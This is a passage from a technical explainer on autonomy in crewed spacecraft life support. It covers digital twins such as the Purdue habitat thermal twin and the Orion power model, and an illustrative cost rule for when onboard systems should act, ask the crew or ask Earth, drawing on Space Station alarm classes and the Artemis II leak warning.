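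On 24 March 2026 NASA announced that it would pause Gateway indefinitely and put the resources into a base on the Moon's surface, as The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026) reports. According to *NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan* (2026), the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, avoided calling the station cancelled and left open a return to the idea. The Space Review (2026) reports the announcement as confirmation that NASA would not continue development. By August, *NASA's canceled lunar space station tech* was describing the station as cancelled and its technology as destined for the Moon base. Either way, the vehicle on which NASA planned to use the manager is no longer going ahead. A Moon base that stood empty between crews would need most of the same functions, but its designers would have to write new conditions, priorities and end states.

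## Digital twins: forecasting a fault and rehearsing a response

Engineers write pre-authorised mitigations before launch, based on the condition they expect the spacecraft to be in. Two years into a mission, its filters may have aged, the crew may have bypassed a faulty cable, and one battery may hold less charge. A digital twin is a model of one particular spacecraft that software keeps up to date with data from that spacecraft. It can forecast how a fault will develop given the spacecraft's current condition, and the crew or the software can test a response on the model before trying it on the spacecraft.

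### What counts as a digital twin

The term "digital twin" came out of NASA planning work around 2010, and people in different fields still define it differently. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a twin as a model that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a real system, changes as data arrive from it, can make predictions, and informs decisions. Information has to flow both ways, with readings from the vehicle correcting the model and the model's results affecting what happens to the vehicle.

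Several familiar tools do only part of this:

| Tool | Keeps up with this vehicle's data? | Makes forecasts? | Affects the vehicle in flight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design simulator | No, it represents the vehicle as designed | Yes | No |
| Telemetry display | Yes | No | Only if people work out what the readings mean |
| One-way model, or "digital shadow" | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Digital twin | Yes | Yes | Yes, through software or through people who act on its advice |

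*From Digital Twins to Digital Twin Prototypes* (2024) describes a classification in which a full twin must exchange data automatically in both directions. The National Academies' definition also allows a person to complete the loop by acting on the model's output. This looser definition suits life support better, because a model that warns the crew that a wall will freeze in 40 minutes is useful even if only the crew can act on the warning.

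### One turn of the loop

The carbon dioxide calculation from earlier can serve as a very small twin. Four people in a cabin of 100 cubic metres raise the carbon dioxide pressure by 0.72 mmHg an hour. Suppose that a remover cleans 36 cubic metres of air an hour, or 0.36 of the cabin's volume. (The remover's figures are illustrative.) The pressure *p* then follows

dp/dt = 0.72 − 0.36p

and stays at 2 mmHg, where the two terms cancel out.

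The twin predicts that the sensor will read 2.0 mmHg in an hour, then compares this with the actual reading of 2.33. It uses the difference to correct both the state, the quantities that change from moment to moment (here the carbon dioxide level), and a parameter, a number that describes the equipment. If the trouble began an hour ago, a reading of 2.33 fits a remover that now cleans only 18 cubic metres of air an hour, half its normal rate.

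With the corrected model, the twin forecasts that the level will pass NASA's 3 mmHg limit in just under three hours and settle at 4 mmHg. Extending the last hour's rise in a straight line would put the level past 4.5 mmHg, where crews have reported nausea, in about six and a half hours. In the model, it stays below that point because even a weakened remover takes out more gas as the level rises.

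The twin then simulates the candidate actions. If a faster fan raised the remover's rate by half, the level would settle at 2.7 mmHg. If all four people slept, it would settle at 2.6 mmHg, but only until they woke. The twin can therefore recommend that the crew speed up the fan and inspect the absorbent bed. It then repeats the cycle, starting its next prediction from the corrected values.

The correction could also be wrong. A reading of 2.33 would fit equally well if the remover were working normally and the crew were giving off about 50% more carbon dioxide, perhaps because someone was exercising. In that case the level would settle at 3.1 mmHg instead of 4. Even after four hours, the two explanations would give readings only 0.2 mmHg apart. A good twin weighs both explanations using Bayes' rule until more data arrive or a crew member confirms that someone is on the treadmill.

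### The Purdue thermal twin

Manikkan and colleagues tested most of this loop on readings from HARSH, a test habitat at Purdue University that is partly physical and partly simulated. Ten side panels surround an air-filled bladder. On the Moon, a thick layer of soil over the panels would protect the crew from meteoroids and the cold of the lunar night. At Purdue the soil is simulated on a computer, and chilled fluid runs through plates on most of the panels to make them as cold as the simulated soil would.

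The twin represents the habitat as a network of heat flows, much like an electrical circuit. Each part has one temperature, and heat flows between neighbouring parts in proportion to the difference between them:

C_i × dT_i/dt = Σ (T_j − T_i) / R_ij

Here *C_i* is the heat that part *i* must absorb to warm by one degree, and *R_ij* is the resistance to heat flow between parts *i* and *j*. The network has 17 temperatures: one for the air, 12 for the bladder's inner surfaces, and four that represent unmeasured heat exchanges. Only nine have sensors. The network leaves out most of the detail of a full engineering simulation, but it is small enough that an onboard computer could run it many times.

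The team first fitted the network to the undamaged habitat. For almost 12 hours they varied the temperature of the fluid, taking the outer plates from −55 °C to 40 °C. They used the first 60% of the data to estimate the parameters and the rest to check the predictions, which matched the measurements closely.

The twin has two sets of equations for handling an impact, one for an intact soil layer and one for a damaged layer. For each of nine panels (the tenth is the door), the software estimates how much of the layer's thickness was lost and when. If the estimated loss is above zero, the model switches to the damaged equations from the estimated moment of impact, so nobody has to choose the right model during an emergency. Each Bayesian update produces 750 plausible sets of values. If 555 of them have damage at panels 3 and 7 only, the probability that those are the only damaged panels is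 74%.

### Tests with simulated and measured temperatures

The team began with synthetic data generated from the twin's own equations with added noise. An impact removed 75% of the layer at panels 3, 5 and 7. They then repeated the test with fewer sensors.

| Temperatures available | Damaged panels the twin found |
|---|---|
| Air and panels 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3, 5 and 7 |
| Air and panels 1, 3, 7, 9 | 3 and 7 |
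| Air and panels 1, 7, 9 | 7 |
| Air only | None |

The twin found damage only at panels with a sensor. With air temperature alone, it never found any and continued to report an intact habitat. All the surfaces exchange heat with the air, which blurs the effect of a few cold panels. The twin would have falsely reassured a crew with one cabin thermometer, even though the data came from the same equations it used.

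The twin works on a moving window of recent readings. In the synthetic tests, readings were 250 seconds apart, and the team's final settings used up to 12 of them, or about 50 minutes of data. Depending on the settings, the first correct result came 11 to 25 minutes after the impact. The team rejected one combination of settings because it raised a false alarm about an undamaged panel. Random errors of up to 5% in the readings had little effect on the results when all the damaged panels had sensors, but errors of 50% made the results poor even before the impact.

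The updates became unreliable once the window held only readings from after the impact. The twin detects damage from a change in how the temperatures behave, and the window no longer held earlier readings for comparison. In addition, the switch in the twin's equations can turn on only if the impact falls inside the window. Manikkan and colleagues reply that the crew should have begun repairs by that stage, and that someone should reset the twin once the habitat has recovered.

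For the experiment, the team used temperatures measured in the testbed during a simulated impact that removed 87.5% of the layer at panels 7, 8 and 9. The twin detected the damage at panels 7 and 9 but missed it at panel 8, which has no sensor on its inner surface. Each update took between 2 and 7 minutes on a laptop.

The twin also estimated the time to criticality, which the team defined for this test as the time until a damaged panel's inner surface cooled to −1 °C. The first estimate was too short, and the true time lay above its entire 95% range. The next two ranges were narrower and contained the true time. Underestimating the time is safer than overestimating it, but it could still push a crew into a hasty repair or an unnecessary retreat.

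This is good evidence that a small physical model can detect a known kind of damage from real measurements and estimate how long the crew have. It is weaker evidence about a working habitat. The team switched the heating off to make the effect of the damage easier to see, whereas real heaters would partly hide it. They also adjusted three of the model's constants by trial and error until its temperature drops resembled the testbed's. The paper covers one experimental impact, and nobody acted on the forecasts or used the twin to compare possible repairs.

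### When to compute on board and when to ask Earth

The 2-to-7-minute computing time raises the question of whether a ship should run its twin at all, or send the readings to faster computers on Earth. Gratius, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues have proposed that onboard computation should take less time than communicating with the ground. Adding the ground's own computing time gives a fairer comparison. The onboard twin answers first if

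onboard computing time < signal travel both ways + computing time on Earth

When Mars is near its farthest from Earth, a signal takes 44 minutes to make the round trip, so the onboard laptop would finish an update before an answer arrived from Earth, even if Earth computed it instantly. The round trip falls to 6.3 minutes when Mars is at its closest. A seven-minute update on board would then finish slightly after an instant answer from Earth arrived, but a two-minute update would still finish well before it.

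Light takes less than three seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so computers on Earth can deliver a result before the onboard twin if they finish the calculation in under two minutes. But Manikkan and colleagues give the lunar delay as about 10 minutes in their introduction and as a few seconds when they discuss computing time. With a 10-minute delay, the onboard twin would always produce a result first.

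A spacecraft's computer may also be slower than a laptop. If it were ten times slower, each update would take 20 to 70 minutes, and the advantage at Mars could disappear. Manikkan and colleagues' current method also slows down after an impact, because the software then has more unknowns to estimate. They plan to look for faster methods.

Earth has larger models and people who know the hardware, so a better answer from Earth may be worth waiting for if the fault allows it. For this twin, the ship would have to send only about a hundred temperature readings per update, which even a slow link could carry. The ship could act on its own forecast and treat Earth's as a second opinion, though during a solar conjunction it would have only its own.

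Some faults develop too fast for either. In a cabin of Orion's volume, the one-square-centimetre hole from the earlier calculation lowers the pressure to 70 kPa in six minutes, so a seven-minute update would finish too late. Simple automatic responses still have to handle such faults.

### From one wall to a whole ship

The Purdue twin models only heat. In a 2024 paper on life support twins, Gratius and colleagues set out what a fuller twin would need, and Manikkan and colleagues used that paper as a guide. A fuller twin should combine models of different subsystems, express its estimates as probabilities, include what engineers know about the equipment, and support diagnosis and prognosis. It also has to choose the right model for the situation by itself, because the specialists who would normally choose are on Earth. The Purdue twin does most of this for one kind of fault, but it doesn't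 combine subsystems. Its developers hope to add pressure and air composition.

Combining models is difficult because an error in one can look like a fault in another. For example, low voltage may slow the fan in the carbon dioxide remover. If engineers fit the air model on its own, they will attribute the rising carbon dioxide to a worn bed. A joint fit with the power model could find the real cause, but it has many more unknowns. Gratius, Bergés and Akinci (2025), in *Pruning Bayesian networks for computationally tractable multi-model calibration*, address this by removing variables that matter little to the problem. They use engineering knowledge to choose which ones, and Manikkan and colleagues report that this works better than purely statistical rules. However, the method may remove a variable that normally doesn't matter but is involved in an unusual fault.

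A hierarchy of twins is another way to limit the work. In *Deep-Space Habitat Autonomy Supported by Hierarchical Digital Twin Architecture*, George (2023) proposes separate twins for each system (such as carbon dioxide removal), each element (such as a module) and the whole vehicle. A system twin can follow its own equipment in detail, while the vehicle twin needs only the results that affect other systems.

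One use George describes is answering safety-critical "what if" questions without risking the hardware. The imaginary ship in the previous section shows why the top level matters. With remover 1 already off, a twin of the power system would predict only that disconnecting line 2 would succeed. It would take a twin of the whole vehicle to predict that this would leave nothing cleaning the air.

George sets out seven uses but demonstrates only one, estimating conditions that no sensor measures. On STEVE, the carbon dioxide removal rig in Colorado, software estimated the gas concentration at points along the absorbent bed, in effect adding "virtual sensors", and stored the results in the twin for other programs to request. This tested the lowest level of the hierarchy. George lists linking the levels and verifying the combined models among the problems still to solve.

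In *Interaction Twin in the Middle*, Pischulti, Hwang and colleagues (2026) propose extending digital twins to the crew. Their design has twins of the habitat's systems, twins of individual crew members, and "interaction twins" that represent how people and systems work together, including coordination, team cohesion and how much the crew trust the automation. They apply it to a scenario based on Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, to show how it could help manage workload and share information.

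The idea addresses a real gap, since a correct forecast is of little use to a crew too busy to read it. But it is a proposal, and the model would be much harder to check than a thermal one. No instrument measures trust the way a thermometer measures temperature, and no law as dependable as heat conduction predicts how trust will change.

### The Orion pilot

The best-known NASA example is a model of the Orion spacecraft's electrical power system for Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon. *Orion SysML Model, Digital Twin, and Lessons Learned for Artemis I*, by Pierce, Heeren and Hill, describes the 18-month project, which began in 2020 after engineers had complained for years that they lacked schematics tracing the spacecraft's functions from end to end. The model has more than 9,000 components, about 4,500 connections between them and over 500 electrical loads. One full-time modeller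 built most of it in five months.

The model made it easier to trace the power supply of a misbehaving device. Previously, an engineer had to look up the device in an equipment list, consult a database of connections, find the right circuit card, and follow the wiring through separate drawings, repeating the process until they reached the correct switch. In the model, they could click from one part to the next. Building the model also exposed errors in the official documents, such as mismatched columns in the solar panel data and wiring diagrams that were inconsistent from page to page. A crew far from Earth would need both quick tracing and corrected documents.

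The pilot was not yet a full digital twin by the National Academies' definition, however. The team considered a live telemetry link but decided it wasn't feasible with their time and resources. The model could take in batches of recorded data and simulate solar arrays, switches and batteries. Pierce and colleagues chose a definition that requires synchronisation only "at a specified frequency and fidelity", arguing that a requirement for frequent automatic updates would exclude many useful models. Their definition is reasonable for engineering support, but a model without live data cannot warn anyone about a developing fault.

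Crill and Siegler (2025), in *NASA Astrophysics Division Workshop Summary Report*, also describe the pilot's benefits more strongly than its evaluation supports. They write that the twin cut the time needed to answer questions by days and the staff needed by a factor of ten. Pierce and colleagues make similar claims but report no measured comparison with the old method. In their evaluation, members of the Orion power team used the model to investigate hypothetical anomalies during Artemis I, and found it powerful and approachable. This supports the claim that the model helped them navigate the design, but not a particular saving in time or staff.

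### Has anyone adopted a twin for life support?

Leese and Olthoff wrote in *Combining Life Support Systems with Digital Twins* (May 2026) that digital twins had "not yet been adopted" for life support systems. They date the first research on the subject to 2022, although in 2010 NASA had listed life support as a possible use.

The projects that come closest to being counterexamples are prototypes. NASA's *MBSE (SysML) and Digital Twin Integration to Support Engineering Analysis & Design* describes a twin of the ventilation between modules on Gateway, the lunar station that NASA has since stopped developing. The developers showed the twin to life support designers. A link to live telemetry was only a possibility, and NASA listed an operational version for mission control as future work.

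University teams have gone further in the laboratory. Carnegie Mellon University's *Deep Space Exploration* (2023) describes a demonstration in which doctoral students inserted faults into digital twins of life support equipment and showed NASA how to diagnose them. The article describes use in space as "still years away". UC Davis students have been building two life support testbeds with matching simulations, according to the university's *NASA Environmental Control and Life Support System*. The Purdue work also includes a test on measured temperatures.

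No crew or mission control relies on a twin from any of these projects, so Leese and Olthoff are right if that is what "adopted" means. Their group at the University of Stuttgart is building a small life support system, which it expects to finish towards the end of 2027. The group will use the system to validate a simulation, and then let the twin control the hardware.

Leese and Olthoff also propose a separate program that checks every command from a twin against permitted limits. The program blocks any command outside those limits, and the twin has to search for another. This would stop a twin from overheating an absorbent bed, for example, but it would not stop a command that is within the limits yet wrong for the situation, such as switching off a healthy remover because of a mistaken forecast.

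### When the fault changes the system

Engineers fit a twin to healthy equipment. A fault changes that equipment, so the twin's forecasts may be least accurate when the crew need them most. The National Academies note more generally that a system can enter conditions far from those in which engineers first checked its model, and that engineers may have to rebuild much of the model after a major change.

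The small carbon dioxide twin can give badly wrong results when its equations leave out a fault. Suppose that a hole of one square centimetre opens in the cabin and lets out about 72 cubic metres of air an hour, along with the carbon dioxide in it. The carbon dioxide reading falls. The software can adjust only the remover's rate, so it fits the data by tripling that rate, from 36 to 108 cubic metres an hour. The twin would then show the remover working unusually well while the cabin was losing air. A pressure alarm would alert the crew, but anyone who kept using the twin would be planning with a false model.

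One remedy is to include the damage in the model's equations. The Purdue twin does this for impacts, with a damaged version of each panel. This works for faults that engineers have foreseen, but the twin may mistake an unforeseen fault for one of these. In the Purdue model, only a thinner soil layer can make a wall cool suddenly, so the software would probably report an impact if cold fluid leaked behind a panel. Adding every plausible fault soon requires a lot of computation. Nine panels that can each be intact or damaged give 512 combinations, and a second possible fault at each panel raises the number to 262,144.

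Another remedy is for the twin to state how uncertain it is. The National Academies want every prediction to come with a level of confidence, and in the Purdue tests confidence fell around the time of the impact, which is what a crew would want. But the stated uncertainty covers only the possibilities in the model. The true time to criticality fell outside the range given with the first estimate, and the twin that had only air temperature data kept reporting that the habitat was intact. Forecasts made just before the impact were also wrong, although no twin could have avoided that.

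Designers can partly cover this gap with a check that doesn't depend on the list of known faults. If large residuals remain after the software has tested every explanation it has, something is happening that the model doesn't contain, and the crew should stop relying on its forecasts. But this check can miss a fault when a wrong explanation fits the readings. In the example of the hole, the tripled cleaning rate fits the carbon dioxide readings perfectly. The software would detect the error only if it also compared the result with the cabin pressure, or had a rule that a remover's cleaning rate cannot suddenly triple.

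The third remedy is to reset the twin after a fault or repair and refit it to the changed system. In a simple case George describes, recalibration after a restart removes a constant error from the twin's estimates. A damaged habitat would need much more. The Purdue team took almost 12 hours to fit their network, cycling the outer plates through 95 degrees. A crew could hardly do that to the walls of an occupied habitat. They would have to refit the model from ordinary temperature changes, which contain less information, and use wider margins until they had validated it again. Manikkan and colleagues leave resets and the effects of ageing to future work.

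The timing of a reset is also a problem. If the software resets too early, it may discard the readings from before the fault, which the Purdue twin needed to detect the damage. If it waits too long, the moving window discards them anyway. The software could avoid this by saving a copy of the model and data from just before the fault, then running the old and new versions side by side until one clearly predicts better.

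The Purdue tests partly supported the objection. The twin was wrong at the moment of impact, became useful within about 10 to 25 minutes, and in the synthetic runs became unreliable again when the window moved on. If a wall cools slowly, a correct forecast during the useful period could still give a crew time to act. But a forecast whose stated range misses the actual values soon after a fault is a poor basis for an irreversible action, unless other evidence supports it or waiting would be worse.

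## When the system must ask: setting escalation thresholds

Acting on an uncertain forecast can be right if waiting for a better one would be worse. That depends on how likely the fault is, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and how soon someone can respond. Before flight, designers combine these factors into an escalation threshold, the condition that determines whether the onboard system acts, asks a person or keeps monitoring.

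### Four choices

When a system suspects a fault, it can act and report, as the space station's software does when it closes the overboard valves during a leak. It can ask a person and change nothing until they answer. It can ask, but take a default action if nobody answers by a deadline. Or it can keep watching until more readings make the fault clearer.

The station's software may enter only two of its seven operating modes by itself, according to a NASA crew training manual (1998). One is survival mode, which is for a major failure when no operator is in control. Its main triggers are repeated battery voltage problems and loss of internal cooling, and the crew or the ground can disable the automatic switch to it. The other is standard mode, which the software may enter only from the mode for weightlessness experiments. A person has to command every other change, including a switch to the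 mode for docking or the one for raising the orbit.

### The station's alarm classes

The station sorts its alarms into four classes. The definitions and examples in this table come from the same manual.

| Class | Meaning | Examples | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, emergency | A threat to life that needs immediate crew action | Fire or smoke, rapid pressure change, toxic air | The crew lead |
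| 2, warning | A failure that needs immediate correction to avoid major harm to the mission, or loss of the station or crew | Loss of the main guidance computer, high cabin pressure | The crew or the ground |
| 3, caution | A problem that is not urgent but could become a warning | Loss of the backup guidance computer | The ground, or the crew if out of contact |
| 4, advisory | Information about the state of a system | A tripped power switch | Nobody has to respond at once |

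Tobias and McMillan explain that the crew lead in emergencies because the station may be out of contact when one starts. NASA therefore writes emergency procedures that the crew can follow without mission control or onboard computers.

By contrast, astronauts deal with a caution only if the control centres are out of contact, according to Uhlig, a flight director at the Columbus Control Centre in Germany. Uhlig describes a caution that sounded during a night shift, when a memory unit in the European laboratory stopped communicating with the central computer. A second unit had already taken over. Controllers spent the rest of the shift reading log files, and specialists later blamed space radiation.

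That arrangement suits a station that loses contact for minutes at a time. A Mars crew would lose contact for two weeks or more at solar conjunction and would then have to handle every caution itself. Even when the crew was in contact, a caution that could become a warning within an hour could not wait for a reply from Earth. Designers of a Mars ship would have to sort cautions by how long they can wait, which the station's classes do only roughly.

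To reduce nuisance alarms, controllers can also suppress a caution, which turns off the lights and tones that would wake the crew but leaves a message on the screens. If they inhibit the caution instead, the central computer does not process it at all, which also removes the message that a controller might have noticed.

### A rule for acting or asking

A simple calculation can show when a system should act without waiting for an answer. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a flight rule. It uses five quantities:

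- *p*, the chance that the fault is real
- *L*, the loss if nobody stops a real fault
- *F*, the cost of acting, whether or not the fault is real
- *e*, the chance that acting stops a real fault
- *q*, the chance that a real fault turns critical before a reply arrives

Suppose that the reply settles whether the fault is real, and that the action works just as well later as long as the fault has not turned critical. Acting at once always costs *F*, and a real fault still causes the loss if the action fails:

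cost of acting = F + p(1 − e)L

Asking costs nothing if the fault is not real. If it is real, the reply comes too late with probability *q*, and the loss is *L*. Otherwise the system acts when the reply arrives:

cost of asking = p[qL + (1 − q)(F + (1 − e)L)]

Subtracting one from the other shows that acting at once is better when

p q e L > F(1 − p + p q)

The left side is the loss that prompt action prevents. The right side is what the system saves by asking, because it avoids *F* if the fault turns out to be false (probability 1 − *p*) or if a real fault turns critical first (probability *pq*).

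With *p* = 0.05, *L* = 1,000, *F* = 10 and *e* = 1, the condition becomes 50*q* > 9.5 + 0.5*q*. The system should ask only if *q* is below about 0.19. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Act at once if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| Fault less likely (*p* = 0.01) | Never; always ask |
| Fault more likely (*p* = 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Cheaper action (*F* = 1) | 0.02 |
| Costlier action (*F* = 100) | Never; always ask |
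| Action works half the time (*e* = 0.5) | 0.39 |

If *peL* is no greater than *F*, acting without an answer isn't worthwhile, however long the reply takes, because the expected benefit doesn't outweigh the downside. It may still be worth asking about the fault.

### Who can answer in time

The value of *q* depends on who answers. Suppose a real fault is equally likely to turn critical in any minute and takes two hours on average to do so. The chance that it turns critical within *t* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*t*/120). The ground's reply times below include 15 minutes of analysis, as in the Mars replay of the 2013 cooling failure.

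| Who answers | Time to a reply | *q* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crew member who is awake | 2 min | 0.02 | Ask |
| Earth, from the Moon | 15 min | 0.12 | Ask |
| Earth, with Mars at its closest | 21 min | 0.16 | Ask |
| Earth, with Mars near its farthest | 59 min | 0.39 | Act |

The break-even reply time is about 26 minutes, so the same fault could wait for Earth in one part of a Mars mission but not in another. The threshold should therefore change with the signal delay. The crew can answer in time in every row if they can tell whether the fault is real.

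The crew may not be able to tell whether a fault is real. Suppose they are equally likely to be right about real faults and false alarms, and that dismissing a real fault leads to the full loss. By the same arithmetic, asking them is better than acting at once only if they are right at least 85% of the time. Earth has more experts, who may be right more often, but near maximum distance even a perfect answer would arrive too late to be worth waiting for.

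Faster faults leave little time even for people on board. If the fault turned critical after ten minutes on average, the crew would have to answer within about two minutes. In *Alerts*, a presentation for designers of commercial stations, Holden (2024) notes that space station crews find the alarm tones hard to tell apart in the first few seconds, especially when waking up. They then have to float to a panel or laptop to find out what is wrong. A two-minute limit might suit someone already at a display but not a sleeping crew.

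Watching a little longer can be better than either acting or asking. Suppose a second, independent sensor would confirm a real fault 95% of the time and wrongly confirm a false one 10% of the time. If it confirms the fault, *p* rises from 5% to 33%, and the system should act if *q* is above just 0.02. It could still ask a crew member who would answer within two minutes, but it should not wait for an answer from Earth, even if it is at the Moon. If the second sensor does not confirm the fault, *p* falls to 0.3%, and the system should not act without an answer. During the one-minute wait for this reading, a real two-hour fault has a less than 1% chance of turning critical.

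### Default actions at a deadline

A reply may come late or never. A deadline protects against this, and designers can calculate it by working backwards:

deadline = time to criticality − time the action needs − safety margin

In the earlier example, a carbon dioxide remover fails in a cabin of 100 cubic metres, where the alarm sounds at 3 mmHg and the critical level is 4.5 mmHg. The crew have 126 minutes between the two. If a spare remover needs 20 minutes to take effect and designers want another 20 in reserve, the system can wait 86 minutes for an answer before starting the spare itself. A reply from Mars after 59 minutes would be in time. In a cabin of Orion's volume, the crew have only about 25 minutes, so the deadline has already passed when the alarm sounds and the system should start the spare at once.

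The station's ten-minute limit on searching for a leak is a deadline of this kind, although the crew apply it. Tobias and McMillan explain that NASA chose ten minutes so that the crew would still have time to reach a safe place. Crews recalculate the reserve time whenever they close off a module, and software would also have to recalculate its deadline whenever its forecast of the time left changed.

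Deadlines are most useful when the danger grows with time, as it does when a cabin is losing air. If a fault is equally likely to turn critical in any minute, and asking was the better choice at the start, it remains the better choice until the reply is due, so the deadline matters only if the reply is overdue.

Designers also have to decide what the system should do when the crew does not answer. They may be asleep, busy with another fault or unable to reach a display. If no one answers, the system can start a spare remover, but it must not vent all the cabin air to clear smoke, because the crew may not have their suits on.

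### What the rule leaves out

When responding to a possible fault and not responding both endanger the crew, designers can apply the rule without putting a price on human life by expressing *L* and *F* as chances of losing the crew. If a fault would kill the crew one time in ten and the response one time in a thousand, *L* is 100 times *F*. NASA's flight rules also avoid naming a price, by ranking crew safety first, vehicle safety second and mission success third, but a strict ranking can't settle a case where both choices endanger the crew. If *L* were infinite, the system would have to respond to every flicker of a sensor, and some responses, such as an emergency return, are themselves dangerous. To compare a risk to life with lost research, designers still have to judge how much research a given reduction in risk is worth.

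The probabilities are uncertain too. With a 59-minute wait for Earth, acting is the better choice in the example when *p* is above about 2.5%. Engineers who know only that *p* lies between 1% and 20% cannot tell from that range whether to act or wait. If they trust an average value of *p*, they can use it, because the expected loss from each choice changes in proportion to *p*. Otherwise, another reading may help more than a more elaborate calculation.

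A single value of *F* also doesn't show whether an action can be undone. If Earth can reverse a mistaken shutdown an hour later, the ship loses an hour of service, but if the shutdown damages the machine, the ship loses a spare for the rest of the mission. Acting can also destroy evidence, since a stopped pump no longer produces the flow readings that might have explained the fault. For reversible actions, the system can act and ask at the same time, then use the answer to decide whether to undo the action.

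Finally, the rule treats each alarm in isolation. Responding to 29 alarms a year for three years, at a cost of 10 each, would cost 870, nearly as much as one loss of 1,000. Responding is still worthwhile if 5% of the alarms are real, because about four losses would otherwise follow. But repeated responses may wear out equipment and lead people to ignore alarms, so *F* may grow. A sensor's history of false alarms should also lower *p* for its next alarm.

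### Why practice uses fixed limits and hazard categories

Operators mostly avoid such calculations during a flight. Chen and colleagues list three categories of leak by how fast the pressure falls: rapid (at least 0.87 mmHg a minute), fast (0.4 to 0.87) and slow (below 0.4). By the reserve-time formula, a crew starting at normal pressure would have about 6.4 hours at 0.87 mmHg a minute and 14 hours at 0.4. Teams deal with slow leaks over days or months, outside the emergency procedures.

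NASA assigns each material a toxicity hazard level from 0 to 4 before it flies. As a rule of thumb, the crew must contain the material in one more layer than its hazard level, so a level 2 material needs three layers.

The advantages of fixed limits are that engineers can test them before flight, crews can memorise them, and everyone can predict what the software will do. Nobody has to estimate a probability while an alarm is sounding, and a crew whose computers have failed can still compare a pressure gauge with a number on a card.

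Their weakness is that they depend on assumptions about the situation. On the station, crews put on masks when the air contains 200 parts per million of carbon monoxide, or 5 of hydrogen chloride or hydrogen cyanide. Those limits are based on the assumption that nobody will breathe such air for more than four hours before something is done to clean it. That may not hold on a ship with one cabin and a damaged air cleaner. A leak limit has a similar problem, because 6.4 hours may be ample for a crew with a docked return vehicle but far too little for a crew months from Earth.

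Hazard categories rank how severe a harm would be, not how likely it is. Station crews learn to treat any unexpected toxic-air alarm as an ammonia leak, although Tobias and McMillan describe such a leak as the least likely of the emergencies crews prepare for. NASA has reason to train them this way because a leak is also potentially the most severe. But a hazard's category alone is not enough to decide how many false alarms to accept.

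The cost rule takes likelihood and delay into account, but its inputs may be little more than guesses, and someone could choose *L* to get the answer they wanted. It is also harder for a crew to predict than fixed limits. A sensible compromise is to use the rule before flight to set the fixed limits, with separate values for different signal delays, flight phases, and crewed or uncrewed operation. The onboard software then only has to pick the right limit and compare a reading with it.

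### How many alarms are real

The example's *p* of 5% is close to a rough estimate from the station's record. If each of the 1.7 urgent incidents a year set off exactly one of the 29 Class 2 alarms, about 6% of those alarms would signal an urgent incident.

That figure is uncertain because Vera shows the two counts side by side without matching them, and they may not overlap. An urgent incident might set off a Class 1 alarm, many Class 2 alarms or none. If each incident set off five Class 2 alarms, the share would be 29%. If only half the incidents set off a single Class 2 alarm, it would be 3%. The other alarms are not all false, either. For example, the loss of the main guidance computer needs an immediate response, but the crew and ground may know exactly what has failed.

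When real trouble is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. A detector that makes one judgement a day, catches 99% of urgent incidents and is wrong on 1% of quiet days would give about 1.7 real alarms and 3.6 false ones a year, so only a third would be real. If it were wrong on 7.5% of quiet days, it would give about 29 alarms a year, as many as the station has, and 94% of them would be false.

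The station's smoke detectors are an extreme case, with at least 20 false alarms in a row, but the next alarm could still be real. If 14% of such alarms were real, a run of 20 false ones would happen about 5% of the time, so the record makes a higher rate unlikely but cannot rule out a lower one.

Suppose the true figure is only 0.1%, the automatic response stops half of all fires, and a fire would always become critical before anyone answered (*q* = 1). Under the rule, the system should respond automatically if a fire would be more than 2,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. A fire could kill the crew or force them to abandon the station, whereas a false alarm interrupts some work and causes some wear on equipment, so the automatic response is easy to defend.

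The rule also helps explain why NASA disables the detectors during dusty work. Dust makes a false alarm much more likely, which lowers *p*, and people nearby may notice smoke within seconds, which lowers *q*. This reasoning does not cover a fire behind a panel that nobody sees or smells.

### Artemis II's suspected cabin leak

On 2 April 2026, the four Artemis II astronauts were in Earth orbit, preparing for the engine burn that would send Orion around the Moon, when a message warned of a suspected cabin leak. The pilot, Victor Glover, recalls the event in *'Cabin leak suspected'* (Dobrijevic, 2026). The warning came about 15 minutes before the burn, and the outcome could have been very different if it had come five minutes later.

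Reports differ on when the alert came. Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, puts it 20 minutes after the burn. But in Folhapress' *Mensagem de alerta causou 'pequena surpresa' a astronautas da Artemis 2* (2026), Glover's crewmate Jeremy Hansen also says it came before the burn, with less than 20 minutes to go. Hansen wondered whether they would have to cancel the burn, put on their spacesuits and find a way home within a day. Houston confirmed that cabin pressure was good, which the crew could also see on board, and the burn went ahead. Flight director Judd Frieling later called the warning a "false indication", according to JOE.ie.

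Asking was clearly right here, because an answer took minutes at most, checking the pressure took almost no effort, and cancelling the burn could have ended the mission. The burn also set a deadline. Until then the crew could get home within about a day, but the flight after the burn lasted eight days, and Orion's suits can support a crew for at most six. If nobody had been able to confirm that the cabin was sound, staying in Earth orbit would have been the safer default.

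Five minutes could have affected the check, because a small leak takes time to lower the pressure noticeably more than ordinary cooling does. In a cabin of 20 cubic metres at sea-level pressure, a hole of one square millimetre would lower the pressure by 0.6 kPa in ten minutes and 0.9 kPa in 15. Cooling by one degree would lower it by about 0.3 kPa.

A similar warning before arrival at Mars would be harder to handle. A ship that skips its orbit-insertion burn flies past the planet, so neither burning nor waiting is a safe default. Confirmation from Houston could arrive within 15 minutes only if Mars were close to Earth, and even then Houston would have little time for analysis. The crew would have to rely on their own gauges, which were right on Artemis II.

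The flight had other false alarms. At a briefing, NASA's Orion manager, Howard Hu, attributed alarms from various environmental sensors to conservative limits, which NASA would adjust for Artemis III (Berger, 2026, *As Artemis II zooms to the Moon*). Berger does not say whether the leak warning was among them. Looser limits would reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real faults, leaving less time to get an answer. A false alarm and a missed leak are both more harmful than usual just before an irreversible burn, so one limit for the whole flight may not be the best choice.

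### The ammonia alarm of January 2015

The station's false ammonia alarm in 2015 called for the opposite decision. The Christian Science Monitor's *Crew evacuates US segment of space station* reports that controllers took the alarm seriously because pressure was rising in both the cabin and one of the station's water cooling loops, which could mean ammonia was leaking in.

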